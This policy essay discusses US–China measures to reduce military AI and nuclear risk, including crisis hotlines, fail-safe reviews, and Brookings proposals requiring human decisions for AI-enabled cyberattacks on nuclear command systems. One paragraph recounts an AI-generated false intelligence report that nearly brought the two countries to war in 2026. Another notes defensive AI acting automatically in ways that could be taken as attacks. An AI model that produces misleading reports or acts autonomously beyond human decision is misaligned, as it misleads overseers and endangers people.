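Hotlines have a longer record, starting with the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. War on the Rocks recounts that the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add nuclear risk reduction centres, which operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used the link between them to assure the Kremlin that its defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. ECFR proposes that China set up a similar centre.

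Even with a hotline in place, the other side may not answer. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. That delay would make a hotline useless in the first ten minutes of a crisis. Beijing could partly solve the problem by letting duty officers send a few messages that leaders had approved beforehand, such as "this is a test launch".

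The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after the September 2026 summit would have the same weakness, though it could still help in slower crises. War on the Rocks recounts that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that turned out to be false. A call might have cleared this up, but only if somebody had doubted the report enough to ask. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that regular talks would help each side distinguish an accident with an AI-enabled weapon from intentional use.

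A government can conduct a national fail-safe review without a foreign partner. According to the European Leadership Network commentary, the review should examine whether existing safeguards still work as AI enters the system, whether someone could corrupt the data, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. It might find weaknesses like the one behind the alarms of June 1980, when a failed chip put false missile counts into routine messages that tested the communication lines. But the government would be assessing its own systems in secret, so rivals would benefit from the repairs without being able to confirm them.

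### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Both belong to an unofficial US–China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

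Sisson's rule would make an accidental attack less likely, but it could also make any accident that did happen look deliberate. Suppose an American warning network fails three minutes into an alarm, and investigators trace the fault to Chinese software. A president who trusted China to follow the rule would conclude that a person had ordered the attack. Without the rule, he might have suspected a malfunction. The rule therefore works best together with Jiang's hotline, which Beijing could use to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

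The proposals would also need a definition of an attack. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might see the response as an attack and retaliate. Each government could then say that its own system had acted only in defense.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Jiang (2026) had himself written in May that an earlier unofficial dialogue warned about cyberattacks on nuclear systems, but that its points did not appear in US–China policy.

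### A start or a substitute?

Supporters of these steps see them as preparation for binding limits. The European Leadership Network commentary argues that voluntary measures can proceed alongside treaty talks and establish practices that a treaty could later build on. There is some historical support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972, the same month as their first limits on strategic missiles, and they agreed on the risk reduction centres in the same year as the INF Treaty. The smaller agreements did not prevent the larger ones, though better relations may have produced both.

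Even people who want talks disagree about how much to seek from them. McGuire, the former State Department official, thinks the US–China dialogue should aim for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. It argues that even a set of agreed red lines, which the analyst Paul Triolo favours, is too much to expect from the next phase.

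The opposing view is that governments will take only the easy steps. War on the Rocks favours confidence-building measures but concedes that negotiating them can become an end in itself and that states can easily abandon them. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document. Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the Shenzhen sentence on nuclear war positive but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric," according to The Korea Times.

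The worry that talks about hotlines and notifications will displace binding limits is weak for launch on warning and weapon numbers, because disputes over silos, missile defence and the size of arsenals would block those limits anyway. The worry is more serious for a rule against launching without a human decision, since Washington and Beijing have already promised something close to it and its value depends little on inspectors. They could use years of such talks as an excuse to leave that rule voluntary, and Russia could use the talks as an excuse not to adopt it.
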